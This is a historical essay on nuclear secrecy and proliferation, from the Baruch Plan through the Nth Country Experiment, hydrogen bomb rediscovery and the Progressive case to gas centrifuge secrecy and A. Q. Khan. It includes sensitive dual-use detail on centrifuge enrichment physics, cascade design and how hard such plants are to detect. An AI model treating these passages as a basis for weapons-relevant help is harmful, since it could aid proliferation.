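Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present the plan. On 14 June 1946, Baruch told delegates to the United Nations commission that they had to choose "between the quick and the dead" (Baruch, 1946, *The Baruch Plan*). He kept the Authority but left more of the mining and refining to private companies. Countries that broke the rules would now face swift punishment, which the permanent members of the Security Council could not veto. Time's *Faces to the Sun* reported that delegates applauded the speech and then complained in private that the veto clause was unrealistic.

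Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed a treaty banning atomic weapons and requiring their destruction within three months. Each country would punish violations under its own laws, and the veto would remain. This would have required the United States to disarm before anyone could check what the Soviet Union was doing. On 31 December ten members of the commission voted for Baruch's plan, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Soviet abstention effectively ended the plan, because the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council.

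Some historians blame the American terms. One, cited by Zaidi and Dafoe, calls Baruch's plan an "obvious propaganda ploy". Henry Wallace, the American commerce secretary, complained that the Soviet Union's only two bargaining advantages were that the Americans knew neither its uranium deposits nor the state of its research. Baruch wanted a survey of Soviet resources at the start, while the United States still had its bombs and factories and could withdraw. Oppenheimer later described the plan as "a negotiating position, not a basis for agreement".

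Other historians doubt that Stalin would have accepted any plan. He had committed himself fully to a Soviet bomb after Hiroshima and opposed letting foreign inspectors into the country. Forty years later Gromyko said he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb. The Soviet papers in the Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* show that Stalin and Molotov followed the talks closely but did not necessarily believe an agreement was possible or even desirable.

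Zaidi and Dafoe think the talks would have failed for several reasons. The strongest seems to be that inspection thorough enough to reassure the United States would have exposed military secrets that Soviet leaders thought their country needed to survive. This problem applied to the consultants' original plan as well as to Baruch's. The consultants also wanted to begin by surveying and controlling raw materials, and they left open when America would stop making bombs. Summerscales reports that Soviet officials were cautiously interested in the original plan, so a gentler proposal might have kept the talks going longer, but it would still have required foreign geologists to travel through the Soviet Union.

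The dispute over the veto probably mattered less than it seemed at the time. If a great power had seized the Authority's plants, the only effective penalty would have been war, and no Security Council vote could have made that threat much stronger or weaker.

### The Atomic Energy Act of 1946

Congress wrote secrecy into law while the negotiations were still under way. The Atomic Energy Act, which Truman signed on 1 August 1946, gave a civilian Atomic Energy Commission control of the American programme. It also created a legal category called Restricted Data, which covered all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissile material, or using that material to generate power, except what the Commission decided to release.

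Under ordinary classification, an official examines a piece of information and decides whether to make it secret. Restricted Data is secret from the moment it exists, which is why lawyers call it "born secret". Read literally, the law covers a physicist who works out a detail of bomb design at home without ever seeing a government document. The government tested that reading in court in 1979, when it tried to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb. Under the 1946 Act, anyone who passed on Restricted Data in order to injure the United States could face execution.

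The Act also barred the Commission from exchanging information with other countries on industrial uses of atomic energy until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed. After the Baruch Plan failed that December, there was no prospect of that. The ban applied even to Britain. Roosevelt had promised Churchill at Hyde Park that the two countries would continue to collaborate fully after the war, but most members of Congress had never heard of the agreement. The British government decided in January 1947 to build its own bomb.

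By 1953 the law had done little to slow the Soviet Union, its main target. Klaus Fuchs had described the implosion bomb to the Soviets in 1945, a year before Congress passed it, and the first Soviet reactor started in December 1946. The law could protect only what spies had missed and what American scientists discovered later.

American officials nevertheless remained confident. Groves still argued in 1948 that Soviet industry could not match American skill, and compared the two countries to an oxcart and an automobile. He also thought that the Soviets would need a revolution in extraction techniques to use their poor uranium ore. This mistake came from underestimating Soviet industry rather than from secrecy, but believing that a secret was safe gave officials one more reason not to question their estimate.

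The law probably slowed Britain, whose scientists had to reconstruct methods they had helped develop. Any delay did the United States little good, because Britain was an ally and had never been the danger Congress feared.

Reactor technology also spread without American help. A French team started a reactor in December 1948, relying partly on members who had worked on the wartime project in Canada. Norway and the Netherlands started one together in 1951. Only the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had tested bombs by 1953, but the law was probably not the reason, because no other government had yet paid for the plants needed to make one.

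At home, the Act made fissile material government property and barred private companies from owning reactors. By 1953 Britain was building a nuclear power station and the Soviet Union was close to completing a small one. American officials began to worry that other countries would sell reactors abroad while American firms could not, and that the buyers would then have no obligations to the United States.

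### Atoms for Peace

On 8 December 1953 President Dwight Eisenhower told the United Nations that the Soviet Union already knew the secret of the bomb, and that other countries, possibly all of them, would eventually learn it. He proposed that the governments with uranium and fissile material give some of it to a new international agency, which would store it safely and supply it for medicine, farming and electricity. Eisenhower presented this as a way to begin without first settling the issue that had defeated the Baruch Plan, worldwide inspection. He also saw a military advantage, noting in his diary that the United States could spare two or three times as much material as the Soviets might contribute.

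Congress passed a new Atomic Energy Act in August 1954. It kept the Restricted Data category but let American companies own reactors under licence, and allowed the government to share reactor technology and fuel with countries that signed an agreement for cooperation. Those countries had to promise not to use what they received for weapons or any other military purpose, and the agreements usually gave American inspectors the right to check. Turkey signed the first in 1955, and dozens of other countries followed. In August 1955, at a United Nations conference in Geneva, scientists from both sides of the Cold War presented large amounts of reactor data that their governments had kept secret, and the Americans and the French described how to separate plutonium from used fuel.

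Weapon design stayed secret, but in 1958 Congress allowed the government to share it with allies that had made "substantial progress" on their own atomic weapons. In practice this meant Britain, which had already tested a hydrogen bomb.

The agency Eisenhower proposed opened in Vienna in 1957 as the International Atomic Energy Agency. It was far weaker than the Authority proposed in 1946. It owned no mines or enrichment plants, and it never became the bank of nuclear material that Eisenhower had described, because supplier countries preferred to make their own deals. Governments could legally enrich uranium and produce plutonium themselves, an arrangement that Barnard and colleagues had called hopeless.

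One part of the 1946 control plan survived in Atoms for Peace. The Authority was to lease fuel to national power stations on terms that let inspectors in. Under Atoms for Peace, a country that wanted a reactor likewise had to accept inspectors as a condition of the sale.

### Did it spread the bomb?

Critics said from the beginning that the programme would help other countries build weapons. Molotov warned the American secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, in 1954 that peaceful reactors would produce more material suitable for bombs. Summerscales concludes that this happened, and that France, India and Pakistan turned their programmes towards weapons after receiving peaceful assistance.

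India is the clearest of these cases. In 1956 Canada agreed to supply it with a research reactor, and the United States provided the heavy water. India promised to use both for peaceful purposes, but neither supplier obtained a right to inspect. India made plutonium in this reactor and used it in its 1974 nuclear explosion. American laboratories had also trained more than a thousand Indian scientists and engineers.

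France is weak evidence for the charge against Atoms for Peace, because it had its own reactor five years before Eisenhower's speech and was already planning to produce plutonium on a large scale. Pakistan received a research reactor from the United States, but the material for its first bombs came from centrifuges based on designs taken from a European company.

Supporters reply that reactors were going to spread anyway, and that the programme persuaded governments to accept inspectors they would otherwise have refused. The French and Norwegian reactors support the first claim, at least for countries with strong science and industry. A poorer country with fewer engineers would probably have waited much longer without help. The supporters' claim about inspectors is stronger. In 1946 the consultants had doubted that any nation would tolerate large numbers of foreign inspectors, but in 1958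 Japan asked the new agency for three tonnes of uranium for a research reactor and agreed to let it inspect how the uranium was used.

India resisted this kind of bargain. During negotiations over the agency's statute, Homi Bhabha, the head of India's atomic programme, argued that inspection would fall on the countries that needed help and spare those that could manage alone. The rules did work that way. Inspectors could check a country's imported reactor and fuel, but not the engineers who had learned to run them. If those engineers built a second reactor from local materials, the agency had no right to enter it unless their government agreed.

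## The Nth Country Experiment and the hydrogen bomb secret

As reactors and trained engineers spread under Atoms for Peace, American officials had to ask how much protection they still got from keeping bomb designs secret. In the 1950s intelligence analysts had discussed the "fourth country problem", or who would get the bomb after the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain. France became the fourth in 1960, and analysts began to write about an "Nth country", meaning any that might come next. In March 1963 President John F. Kennedy warned that there could be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by the 1970s.

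### Designing a bomb from open sources

In the spring of 1964 the weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, asked two physicists, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, to design an atomic bomb without using secret information. Both had just finished their doctorates and had never worked on weapons. Robert Selden joined them in 1965, and Pipkorn left in 1966. The National Security Archive (2025), a research group that publishes declassified documents, has collected what the government has released about this Nth Country Experiment.

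Under the rules, the physicists had to design a bomb with a "militarily significant" explosive power, meaning that a small number of them would noticeably affect a small nation's foreign relations. They could read anything in the open literature and ask for unclassified technical help, including computer calculations. They still needed security clearances, because whatever they worked out about weapons would be Restricted Data. A committee at the laboratory followed their progress but communicated with them only in writing, so that facial expressions couldn't reveal whether they were on the right track.

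The laboratory had expected the work to take a year, but Dobson and Selden finished their draft report in December 1966, after about three person-years of effort. They had chosen the harder of the two kinds of bomb the United States used in 1945, partly because it had more potential for development and partly because they found it a more appealing problem. They thought they could have designed the simpler kind much sooner. Two reviewers remarked that a real Nth country's government might care more about quick results.

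In April 1967 the laboratory held a "hypothetical test" of the design. James Frank, a veteran weapon designer who edited the project's report, later told the physicists that their bomb would have made "a pretty impressive bang", about as big as the one at Hiroshima. The experiment's conclusion was that a government with limited resources could produce a credible weapon design. Officials at Los Alamos, the CIA and the State Department received briefings, and the State Department called the design workable in a notice. The government still withholds the technical findings.

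The physicists thought they had two advantages over the wartime scientists at Los Alamos. They knew that a bomb could be built, and they could read a large literature on explosives, nuclear physics and reactors published since 1945. The former Soviet spy David Greenglass had also described the Nagasaki bomb in open court, with the Atomic Energy Commission's approval, at the 1951 trial of Julius and Ethel Rosenberg, as Wellerstein recounts in *From classified to commonplace*. Newspapers reported his testimony.

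The experiment is good evidence that secrecy could not keep a basic design from a country with able physicists. It is much weaker evidence about whether such a country could get a bomb. Nobody had to obtain fissile material, and the project estimated that the plants to make plutonium would cost about $60 million to build and $10 million a year to run, with a staff of several hundred. The report apparently had enough detail for a machine shop to make the device, but nobody built or tested one.

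The three men were also unusually good physicists. When an official asked whether any three physicists could have done it, Frank suggested not, since these were in the top quarter of American physics PhDs. They also had the library and computers of a weapons laboratory. They did not think they could have done the same with the hydrogen bomb, because they saw no way to design a credible one without testing.

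### How four countries followed the American hydrogen bomb

A hydrogen, or thermonuclear, bomb uses an atomic bomb to make light nuclei fuse, and can be hundreds of times more powerful than the Hiroshima bomb. In early 1950, when President Truman ordered a crash programme to build one, the government told everyone in its nuclear programme not to discuss technical matters. That year the Atomic Energy Commission had *Scientific American* burn 3,000 copies of an issue because of an article by the physicist Hans Bethe.

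At that point there was no workable design to protect. Edward Teller had pursued the hydrogen bomb for most of a decade, and all his early designs had failed. But scientists kept telling the public that secrecy prevented them from saying more, and Wellerstein argues that this persuaded people that a single great secret existed. In early 1951, a suggestion from the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam led Teller to a design that worked, and the United States tested it in November 1952.

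Four other countries had followed by 1968. The table combines MacKenzie's chronology in *Knowing Machines* with more recent accounts of the Soviet and Chinese tests.

| Country | First atomic test | First hydrogen bomb test | Lag after the American test | Time since its own atomic test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1945 | 1952 | – | 7 years |
| Soviet Union | 1949 | 1953 or 1955 | 9 months or 3 years | 4 or 6 years |
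| Britain | 1952 | 1957 | 5 years | 5 years |
| China | 1964 | 1966 | 14 years | 2 years |
| France | 1960 | 1968 | 16 years | 8 years |

How far the Soviet Union lagged behind the United States depends on what counts as a hydrogen bomb. The device it tested in August 1953 could be dropped from an aircraft and had about 20 times the power of the Nagasaki bomb. According to the Nuclear Museum, an American panel under Bethe analysed debris from the test and concluded that fusion had supplied at most a fifth of the energy, so it was not a "true" hydrogen bomb. Wellerstein and Geist (2017), in *The secret of the Soviet hydrogen bomb*, think people downgrade the device for cultural and nationalistic reasons as well as technical ones. The Soviet Union first tested a bomb in the megaton range, equivalent to a million tonnes of TNT, in November 1955.

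The 1953 device worked differently from the American one, so Soviet designers had not simply copied it. People still argue about where they got the idea for the 1955 bomb. A book by Thomas Reed and Danny Stillman claimed that a spy at Los Alamos supplied it, and Physics Today's *Did the Soviets steal the hydrogen bomb idea from the US?* (2008) reported that historians found the case sketchy but worth investigating. *On the making of the Soviet hydrogen (thermonuclear) bomb* (1996), by the Soviet weapon scientists Khariton, Adamskii and Smirnov, also discussed who had given away the secret. Another theory is that Soviet scientists learned the principle by analysing fallout from the American test. Andrei Sakharov, a leading designer of the bomb, recalled in his memoirs that he and a colleague collected fresh snow to look for fallout, but a chemist poured the sample down the drain. The evidence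 for a leak is thin, and independent rediscovery seems more likely.

Britain tested its hydrogen bomb a year before Congress allowed the American government to share weapon designs with it. Some British scientists had heard the early ideas at Los Alamos, but those ideas did not work, so they had to find a design that did themselves.

China also had little help. The Soviet Union withdrew its weapon specialists in 1960, and *The short march to China's hydrogen bomb* (Zhang, 2024) describes Chinese physicists desperately searching foreign newspapers for details. They still went from starting research to a full-scale 3.3-megaton explosion in less than seven years. China's first hydrogen bomb test came two years and two months after its first atomic explosion, which Zhang notes was the quickest transition of the five countries.

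France tested its first atomic bomb four years before China did, but China was first to test a hydrogen bomb. President Charles de Gaulle complained to an official that France might be the only one of the five nuclear powers without a hydrogen bomb. France is the least clear case of independent rediscovery. Pierre Billaud, a physicist in the French programme, later wrote that a colleague had found the right approach in 1967, but that the programme took it up only after a hint from a senior British weapon scientist.

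Unlike the Americans, all four countries knew from the start that a hydrogen bomb was possible. MacKenzie points out that three of them moved from an atomic bomb to a hydrogen bomb faster than the United States had. The difference between China and France suggests that the priority a government gave the work mattered more than how close its scientists were to American or British secrets. But all four already had atomic bombs and the industry to make them, so their success shows only that secrecy did not stop countries that were already so advanced. It may still have slowed them, but their success doesn't show by how much.

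### *United States v. The Progressive*

The government continued to treat the hydrogen bomb's design as secret long after four other countries had built the bomb. In 1976 Herbert York, a former director of the Livermore laboratory, published a history of the decision to build it. He criticised the secrecy around the bomb but said one central technical fact was still classified and he would not reveal it. Howard Morland, a young journalist who opposed nuclear weapons, decided to find out what it was. He thought secrecy discouraged citizens from questioning nuclear policy. He spent about two years reading public sources, including children's encyclopedias, and talking to former laboratory staff and to physicists without access to secrets. *The Progressive*, a left-wing monthly with a circulation of about 40,000, agreed to publish what he found.

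The Department of Energy sued to stop the article. Its lawyers argued that Morland had probably received secret information, and that the article would be Restricted Data even if he had worked everything out himself. In March 1979 Judge Robert Warren temporarily barred publication, an order that American courts very rarely grant. He heard some of the evidence in closed sessions. Morland and the editors did not attend these because they would have needed security clearances, which would have limited what they could write afterwards. Their lawyers attended but could not tell them what was said.

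The lawsuit drew far more attention to the article than the magazine could have. It also confirmed some of Morland's guesses, since the government would have had little reason to suppress them if they were wrong. Soviet readers had learned in much the same way from the sentence missing from the second edition of the Smyth Report. According to MacKenzie, collecting information about the hydrogen bomb became something of a libertarian cause. A student working for the American Civil Liberties Union found a detailed 1956 weapons report, which officials had declassified by mistake, on the open shelves of the library at Los Alamos. The government accidentally released other classified material during the case.

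A newspaper then published a different account of the secret. The government declared the case moot and dropped it during an appeal. Wellerstein thinks it backed down because it might have lost. *The Progressive* printed the article in its November 1979 issue. Since no higher court had ruled, the government kept its claim that information can be secret from birth even when a private citizen produces it.

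When Morland explained his discovery at a press conference, the journalists were bored. Some other opponents of nuclear weapons thought he had been reckless. But Wellerstein finds that no new country built a hydrogen bomb during the rest of the Cold War, except possibly Israel. He concludes that information was not the main obstacle, because a country also needs atomic bombs, materials, experienced staff and a large nuclear industry. The record after 1979 fits this view but is weak evidence for it, since very few countries had atomic bombs to build on and the Cold War lasted only about another decade. India claimed to have tested a hydrogen bomb in 1998, and North Korea later claimed to have tested one too.

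### Could nuclear weapons be uninvented?

The sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* that people could lose the ability to build a bomb even while the documents survive. A common view is that nobody can uninvent the bomb because the knowledge will always exist. MacKenzie and Spinardi accept this for explicit knowledge, but argue that tacit knowledge survives only if experienced people pass it on. If all countries stopped designing nuclear weapons for perhaps two generations, the last people with the skill would die. A government that wanted the bomb again would have plans and textbooks, but would still have to reinvent much of the work.

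Some of their evidence comes from Los Alamos, where the physicists badly underestimated the job. In May 1942 Robert Oppenheimer thought that three experienced men and perhaps three younger ones could solve the theoretical problems. The first plan for the laboratory provided for 43 people. Less than three years later it had a technical staff of about 3,000, mostly because practical problems that had looked simple turned out to be hard. The Nth Country Experiment makes Oppenheimer's guess look more reasonable, since three physicists did produce a design on paper, but the rest of the work at Los Alamos needed thousands of people.

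The sociologists also interviewed nearly fifty current and retired staff of American weapons laboratories. The designers used computer programs of up to a million lines, but said that even the best left out important physics, and they were pleased when a test came within 25 per cent of a prediction. They relied on judgement to decide when to trust a program. A new designer needed about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained, and in the late 1980s the United States had only about fifty good ones. One designer tried to write a secret textbook of weapon design but gave up. Factories relied on the designers' judgement too, sending those at Livermore 150 to 200 requests a month for each weapon system to ask whether a part with a scratch or other small defect was still good enough.

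Many designers opposed a ban on nuclear testing, and a need for judgement would help their case, so they had a reason to stress the value of experience. MacKenzie replies that the minority who favoured a ban did not deny that judgement mattered. A more serious limitation is that nearly all the designers worked on compact modern weapons with little margin for error, while a crude bomb can tolerate more mistakes.

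Later weapons programmes offer more direct evidence about proliferation. Klaus Fuchs's description of the American bomb reached Yuli Khariton, the head of Soviet bomb design, in 1945, but his team still needed four years to make a copy. Officials wondered why Khariton wanted as many as 70 people, but he eventually needed many times that number. Britain had more than twenty veterans of Los Alamos, who wrote a manual from memory. In 1944 its planners expected an atomic research establishment of fewer than 400 people, but by 1952 the establishment had more than 5,000, over 1,000 of them working on weapons. The British set out to copy the American bomb but ended up with a different design. American officials said China gave Pakistan a proven design, which Pakistani engineers took several years to master.

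Livermore's own first two tests, in 1953, failed, even though its staff could read the reports from Los Alamos. The first left the tower under the bomb standing. But Livermore had chosen to try something new instead of copying what worked, so the failures are weaker evidence than they seem about how much a laboratory can learn from written reports.

These histories don't show how much time each country spent learning to make a bomb, because every foreign programme also had to produce its own fissile material, and the Soviet Union was short of uranium for years. MacKenzie concedes this. He also notes that the first tests of the Soviet Union, Britain, France, China and India all seem to have succeeded, which is surprising if the skills are so hard to learn without a teacher. But North Korea's first test, in 2006, was much weaker than planned.

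### Why a lack of experience delays more than it prevents

Skills that once required an expert can be written down or built into a machine that anyone can buy. Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, gives the example of a standard method for copying DNA. At first each laboratory depended on one technician with "golden hands" who could make it work, but now laboratories buy a machine and learn to operate it. Bomb programmes can also buy computers, furnaces and measuring equipment that Los Alamos had to build or do without.

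Iraq's nuclear weapons programme tested this in the 1980s. Iraq had plenty of money, bought a great deal of specialised equipment from Western companies and collected the open literature thoroughly. When war and then inspectors ended the programme in 1991, it had neither enough fissile material nor a finished design. MacKenzie blames much of this failure on a lack of skilled people, though Israel had also bombed the reactor that may have been Iraq's intended source of plutonium. The equipment evidently saved Iraq some work, but buying it did not provide the people to use it well.

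The simplest objection to the argument about tacit knowledge is that later builders succeeded anyway. Dennis, writing in a CIA journal, accepts this and calls missing experience a "show slower" rather than a show stopper. A programme without it will probably fail more often early on, cost more and take longer. He thinks governments can use the extra time for diplomacy and economic pressure. Preventing engineers from gaining experience would then be worthwhile even if their country could eventually succeed without teachers.

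MacKenzie and Spinardi do not claim much more than this. They compare tacit knowledge to friction, and accept that knowing a bomb is possible would always help anyone trying to rebuild one. Engineers could learn some of the skills in nuclear power stations or from work on conventional weapons. In their newspaper article *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, they also admit that people prepared to take short cuts might put together a crude device reasonably quickly. Uninvention in their sense therefore means that rebuilding would take long enough for other countries to notice. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (Ritchie, 2023) develops the idea into a framework for making disarmament hard to reverse, by breaking up the institutions and materials of a weapons programme as well as letting its skills erode.

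### Whether AI lowers the barrier

If a lack of skill slows a bomb programme, a machine that could supply that skill would shorten the delay. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, argue that large language models, AI systems trained on huge amounts of text, may come to do this. They suggest that a model trained on scientific papers and technical manuals could guide less experienced staff through work that once needed specialists. In their worst case, leading models would match a team of weapon designers within a few years. This could happen without any company intending it, because models that are good at mathematics, programming and science are valuable for many ordinary purposes.

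Allison and Herzog support the argument with a model of a race between hiding a nuclear programme and detecting one. The balance between the two is the concealment score minus the detection score. Concealment starts at 20 and detection at 50, so the balance begins at minus 30. Concealment improves along a smooth curve as AI advances, while detection improves in occasional jumps, because governments have tended to upgrade their methods only after a crisis. If the balance rises above zero, a secret programme becomes more likely to escape notice.

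The starting scores and growth rates are assumptions, and the two political scientists present the model as a way to organise the problem rather than a forecast. The model can show what would follow if AI replaced scarce expertise quickly, but testing whether AI does so would require comparing people working with and without it on tasks that involve physical skill.

Alexander Montgomery studied failed nuclear programmes and found that weak organisations made poor use of foreign help. He doubts that countries with such organisations would do much better with AI. Allison and Herzog answer that AI is already widely used, so most countries will have people who know how to work with it. They compare this to Ukraine, where hobbyist drone racers became the core of the military's drone operations. But those hobbyists already knew how to fly drones, whereas somebody who is good at using a language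 model may never have cast or machined metal.

AI has become much better at mathematics and programming since Allison and Herzog's article appeared, which makes work like Dobson and Selden's easier to repeat. Three young physicists could already do that work in the 1960s. The larger risk may lie in producing fissile material, which has been both the hardest part of a bomb programme and the easiest for outsiders to detect. Allison and Herzog think AI could help engineers design enrichment plants and, combined with 3D printing, make parts that export controls now keep from them.

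## The gas centrifuge: a secret imposed late

In the first years of the nuclear age, the size of an enrichment plant probably held back more countries than the secrecy of bomb designs did. Milan (2025), in *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons*, quotes the nuclear engineer Scott Kemp, a former adviser to the State Department, on the wartime plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. The plant employed some 12,000 people at its peak, covered 44 acres under one roof and used nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit. By the 1960s, Kemp writes, a few engineers and a few dozen technicians with gas centrifuges could enrich enough uranium for one bomb a year in a space the size of a school cafeteria, with power from a single diesel generator. The American government began trying to make centrifuge technology secret in 1960, after it had already published most of what an engineer needed to build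 the basic machine.

### Why a centrifuge plant is small

A gas centrifuge is a hollow cylinder that spins very fast inside a vacuum. Operators feed in uranium hexafluoride, a compound that becomes a gas when gently heated. The spin presses the gas against the cylinder wall, and presses the molecules containing uranium-238 slightly harder because they are heavier. The gas near the axis therefore has a slightly higher proportion of uranium-235.

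Wood, Glaser and Kemp (2008), in *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation*, give the size of this effect as exp(ΔM·v²/2RT), where ΔM is the difference in molecular weight between the two forms of the gas, v is the speed of the wall, R is the gas constant and T is the temperature. At room temperature, the difference between the axis and the wall is about 6 per cent when the wall moves at 300 metres per second and about 13 per cent at 450. A slow circulation along the cylinder increases the difference by carrying the lighter gas to one end and the heavier gas to the other. In a typical machine, the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 in the gas leaving one end is 1.2 to 1.5 times the ratio at the other. The equivalent figure for a stage of a gaseous diffusion plant like Oak Ridge's is at most 1.004.

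A single centrifuge cannot enrich uranium enough for a bomb, so engineers connect many in a cascade. Links in series raise the enrichment, and links in parallel raise the output. Even early centrifuges can reach weapons grade in 30 to 40 stages, while a diffusion plant needs hundreds or thousands of large compressors. A centrifuge plant uses about 160 watts per square metre, roughly as much as a food-preparation building, compared with 10,000 for a diffusion plant. It also leaks very little gas, so heat and leaks are unlikely to reveal it to an outsider who does not already know where to look.

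### What the prisoners carried home

Americans had led the field. Jesse Beams of the University of Virginia separated isotopes of chlorine in a centrifuge in 1934, and in 1941 his uranium project received nearly four times as much money as gaseous diffusion. But his machines kept breaking down, and the Manhattan Project dropped them in 1944. *Zippe's Centrifuges* (Wellerstein 2012) summarises Kemp's argument that the centrifuge could have worked during the war, because the solutions to its problems used engineering mostly known by about 1900. Once diffusion worked, American officials saw little reason to try centrifuges again.

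The Soviet Union did try again, with the help of captured scientists. The German physicist Max Steenbeck and the Austrian Gernot Zippe started from the unsuccessful American design, and by 1953 they and their Soviet colleagues had a reliable machine. Its short rotor spun on the tip of a needle, like a toy top, and loose bearings let it balance itself. Wellerstein points out that the machine needed no special materials and that there was no single secret to it.

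Kemp describes what happened next in a chapter of Sokolski's *Moving Beyond Pretense* (2014), a collection on nuclear power and weapons. The Soviet Union opened its first centrifuge plant in 1957 and added others, while American intelligence repeatedly judged that it had none. Soviet secrecy hid the plants until Russia disclosed them after the Soviet collapse, 34 years after the first one opened. It did much less to contain the design, because the Soviet government let the prisoners go home in 1956.

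Within a year the basic ideas had reached three countries. American officials questioned Zippe, a West German company hired two of the former prisoners, and Dutch engineers learned the principles from one of them in a long conversation at a conference. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *Tracking the technology*, Zippe did not realise how far ahead his Soviet team had been until he attended a conference in 1957.

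In 1958 the Atomic Energy Commission paid Zippe to rebuild the machine at Beams's own university. The Commission considered its other centrifuge research secret, but it made Zippe's reports public. Kemp says it did so because officials doubted that the design had much potential and because classifying a foreigner's work was inconvenient. The reports circulated widely. Mahdi Obeidi, who later ran Iraq's centrifuge programme, wrote that he got his copy from an Italian on the original mailing list.

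### How long other countries would need

In February 1960 the Commission asked Union Carbide, which ran the Oak Ridge plants, how soon other countries could make bomb material with centrifuges. Levin, Batch and Von Halle (1960) answered within two weeks in *Production of Enriched Uranium for Nuclear Weapons*. They considered a hypothetical plant making 50 kilograms of highly enriched uranium a year, enough for at least one bomb. They sorted countries into three classes by industry and technical skill, and estimated how long each would need to produce its first weapon. Their estimate for the United States was four years.

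The company revised its figures in 1964, according to the National Security Archive. By then it knew more about the difficulties, because a Union Carbide team of no more than 15 people had built a working cascade. The new study also covered how much difference it would make if a country knew something of the American work.

| Class | Examples | 1960 estimate | 1964, without knowledge of American work | 1964, with it |
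|---|---|---|---|---|
| X: advanced industry | West Germany, Sweden | 5 years | 8 years | 5 years |
| Y: limited industry | Brazil, Israel | 6.5 years | 9 years | 7 years |
| Z: little industry | Egypt, Cuba (1960); Egypt, Pakistan (1964) | 8 years | Could not do it | 9 years |

According to the 1964 figures, keeping American work secret would delay an advanced country by three years and a moderately advanced one by two. A class Z country would need the knowledge, foreign advisers and imported equipment, all of which Pakistan later obtained.

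These were rough guesses. Levin and colleagues warned that they had no special qualifications for converting American requirements into foreign ones, and no time to investigate thoroughly. They were more confident that the plant they described could be hidden, since it would cover half an acre or less and a year's waste would fit into three steel cylinders. They also expected a better machine based on Zippe's within three years, which would cut the cost of building a plant in a class Z country to about a fifth.

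### The agreement to classify

The United States had already tried to keep the machines from other countries. *The Gas Centrifuge Secret* (Burr, 2015), a study of declassified records, recounts that Brazil secretly sent three chemists to West Germany in 1954 to learn about centrifuges, and tried to buy three small ones from a German firm. At American urging, the Allied occupation authorities blocked the sale. Brazil got its centrifuges a few years later, once West Germany could decide for itself, but they were so weak that they would have needed many years to make enough material for a bomb. When a senator asked in 1960 whether Brazil could copy them, the Commission's director of classification said no, because they were "not the easiest things in the world to produce".

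By then the Soviet Union already had a working centrifuge plant, but American officials wrongly thought West Germany had the most extensive programme in the world. Their immediate worry was that German universities and companies did their research in the open. American secrecy would achieve little if German engineers went on publishing, so Secretary of State Christian Herter and John McCone, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, asked West Germany, the Netherlands and Britain to keep new work secret too.

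McCone did not expect this to work for long. He told a congressional committee that controlling the secret "might be an almost entirely impossible thing", because an industrial country such as Switzerland could develop centrifuges if it chose. He still thought control was "worth trying". He also reasoned that if the United States sold reactor fuel cheaply enough, other countries would have less reason to build enrichment plants. Burr notes that McCone did not explain how cheap fuel would restrain a government that wanted weapons.

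Others worried that secrecy would arouse suspicion. Arthur Hartman of the State Department thought secret nuclear research in West Germany would raise suspicions that the country was breaking its promise not to make nuclear weapons. Karl Carstens, a senior German diplomat, agreed, and suggested that scientists regulate themselves instead, much as American physicists had in 1940. Hartman also expected German companies to suspect that the United States wanted to protect its fuel business. Wilhelm Groth, who led centrifuge research at Bonn, thought state secrecy came a "bit late" and would have only "marginal utility".

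American officials visited Bonn, The Hague and London in July 1960 and found the Germans more willing than they had expected. But each government's decision depended on the others, because German law did not let Bonn classify research that the British or Dutch left open. The British already kept their own work secret, but they thought a country could perhaps use what was already in print to make bomb material, though inefficiently. The Americans accepted this but based their hopes on a point made by Jacob Kistemaker, the head of the Dutch programme, that nobody had yet published the practical know-how.

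News of the talks soon leaked, and in August the trade publication *Nucleonics Week* printed an accurate account. A German diplomat protested that if this was what the Americans called classification, his government "might be better off without it". On 11 October the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* ran front-page stories about a cheaper way to make atomic bombs. The attempt to hide the technology had made many more people aware of its importance, as later happened with *The Progressive*. West Germany went ahead with secrecy anyway, and the Dutch followed early in 1961. The arrangement remained a "gentlemen's agreement", which the Germans refused to formalise.

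The agreement covered new developments, such as faster machines and the design of cascades and plants, because the four governments could not recall Zippe's reports. Only about 500 or 600 Americans had clearance for centrifuge work by the end of 1966, compared with 20,000 for gaseous diffusion and half a million for nuclear weapons. American classifiers assumed that the risk of a leak grows with the number of people who know a secret, and by that measure this one should have been unusually safe. But the Americans had no control over who worked on centrifuges in the Netherlands.

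### A. Q. Khan and his customers

Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands agreed in 1970 to develop centrifuges together, and the next year their companies jointly founded Urenco to sell enrichment, according to Nuclear Engineering International. The Pakistani metallurgist Abdul Qadeer Khan worked for one of Urenco's Dutch contractors. India's nuclear explosion in 1974 prompted him to offer Pakistan his help. He copied centrifuge drawings and information about suppliers, and took them to Pakistan. The 1960 agreement had kept these designs from Pakistan for about fifteen years at most.

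The names of suppliers may have been as useful as the drawings. Pakistan could not make many of the parts or the machines to produce them, so Khan's organisation set up a secret network to buy them abroad. Much of the equipment was dual-use, meaning it also had ordinary industrial purposes, which made the orders easier to disguise. Canadian, Dutch, Swiss, British and especially German engineers helped. The United States and its allies tried to slow the programme, but the National Security Archive describes the effort as half-hearted because Cold War priorities came first.

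The drawings both helped and hindered Pakistan. Montgomery writes that they were incomplete and inaccurate, and showed a machine that Urenco had already abandoned. It had several rotor sections joined by flexible bellows, which made it much harder to build than Zippe's machine, which had a single short rotor. Khan had no explanation of why the designers had chosen particular materials and dimensions. Pakistan dropped its plans for a simpler machine in favour of Khan's design, and eventually built a version that performed worse than the ones most countries developed themselves.

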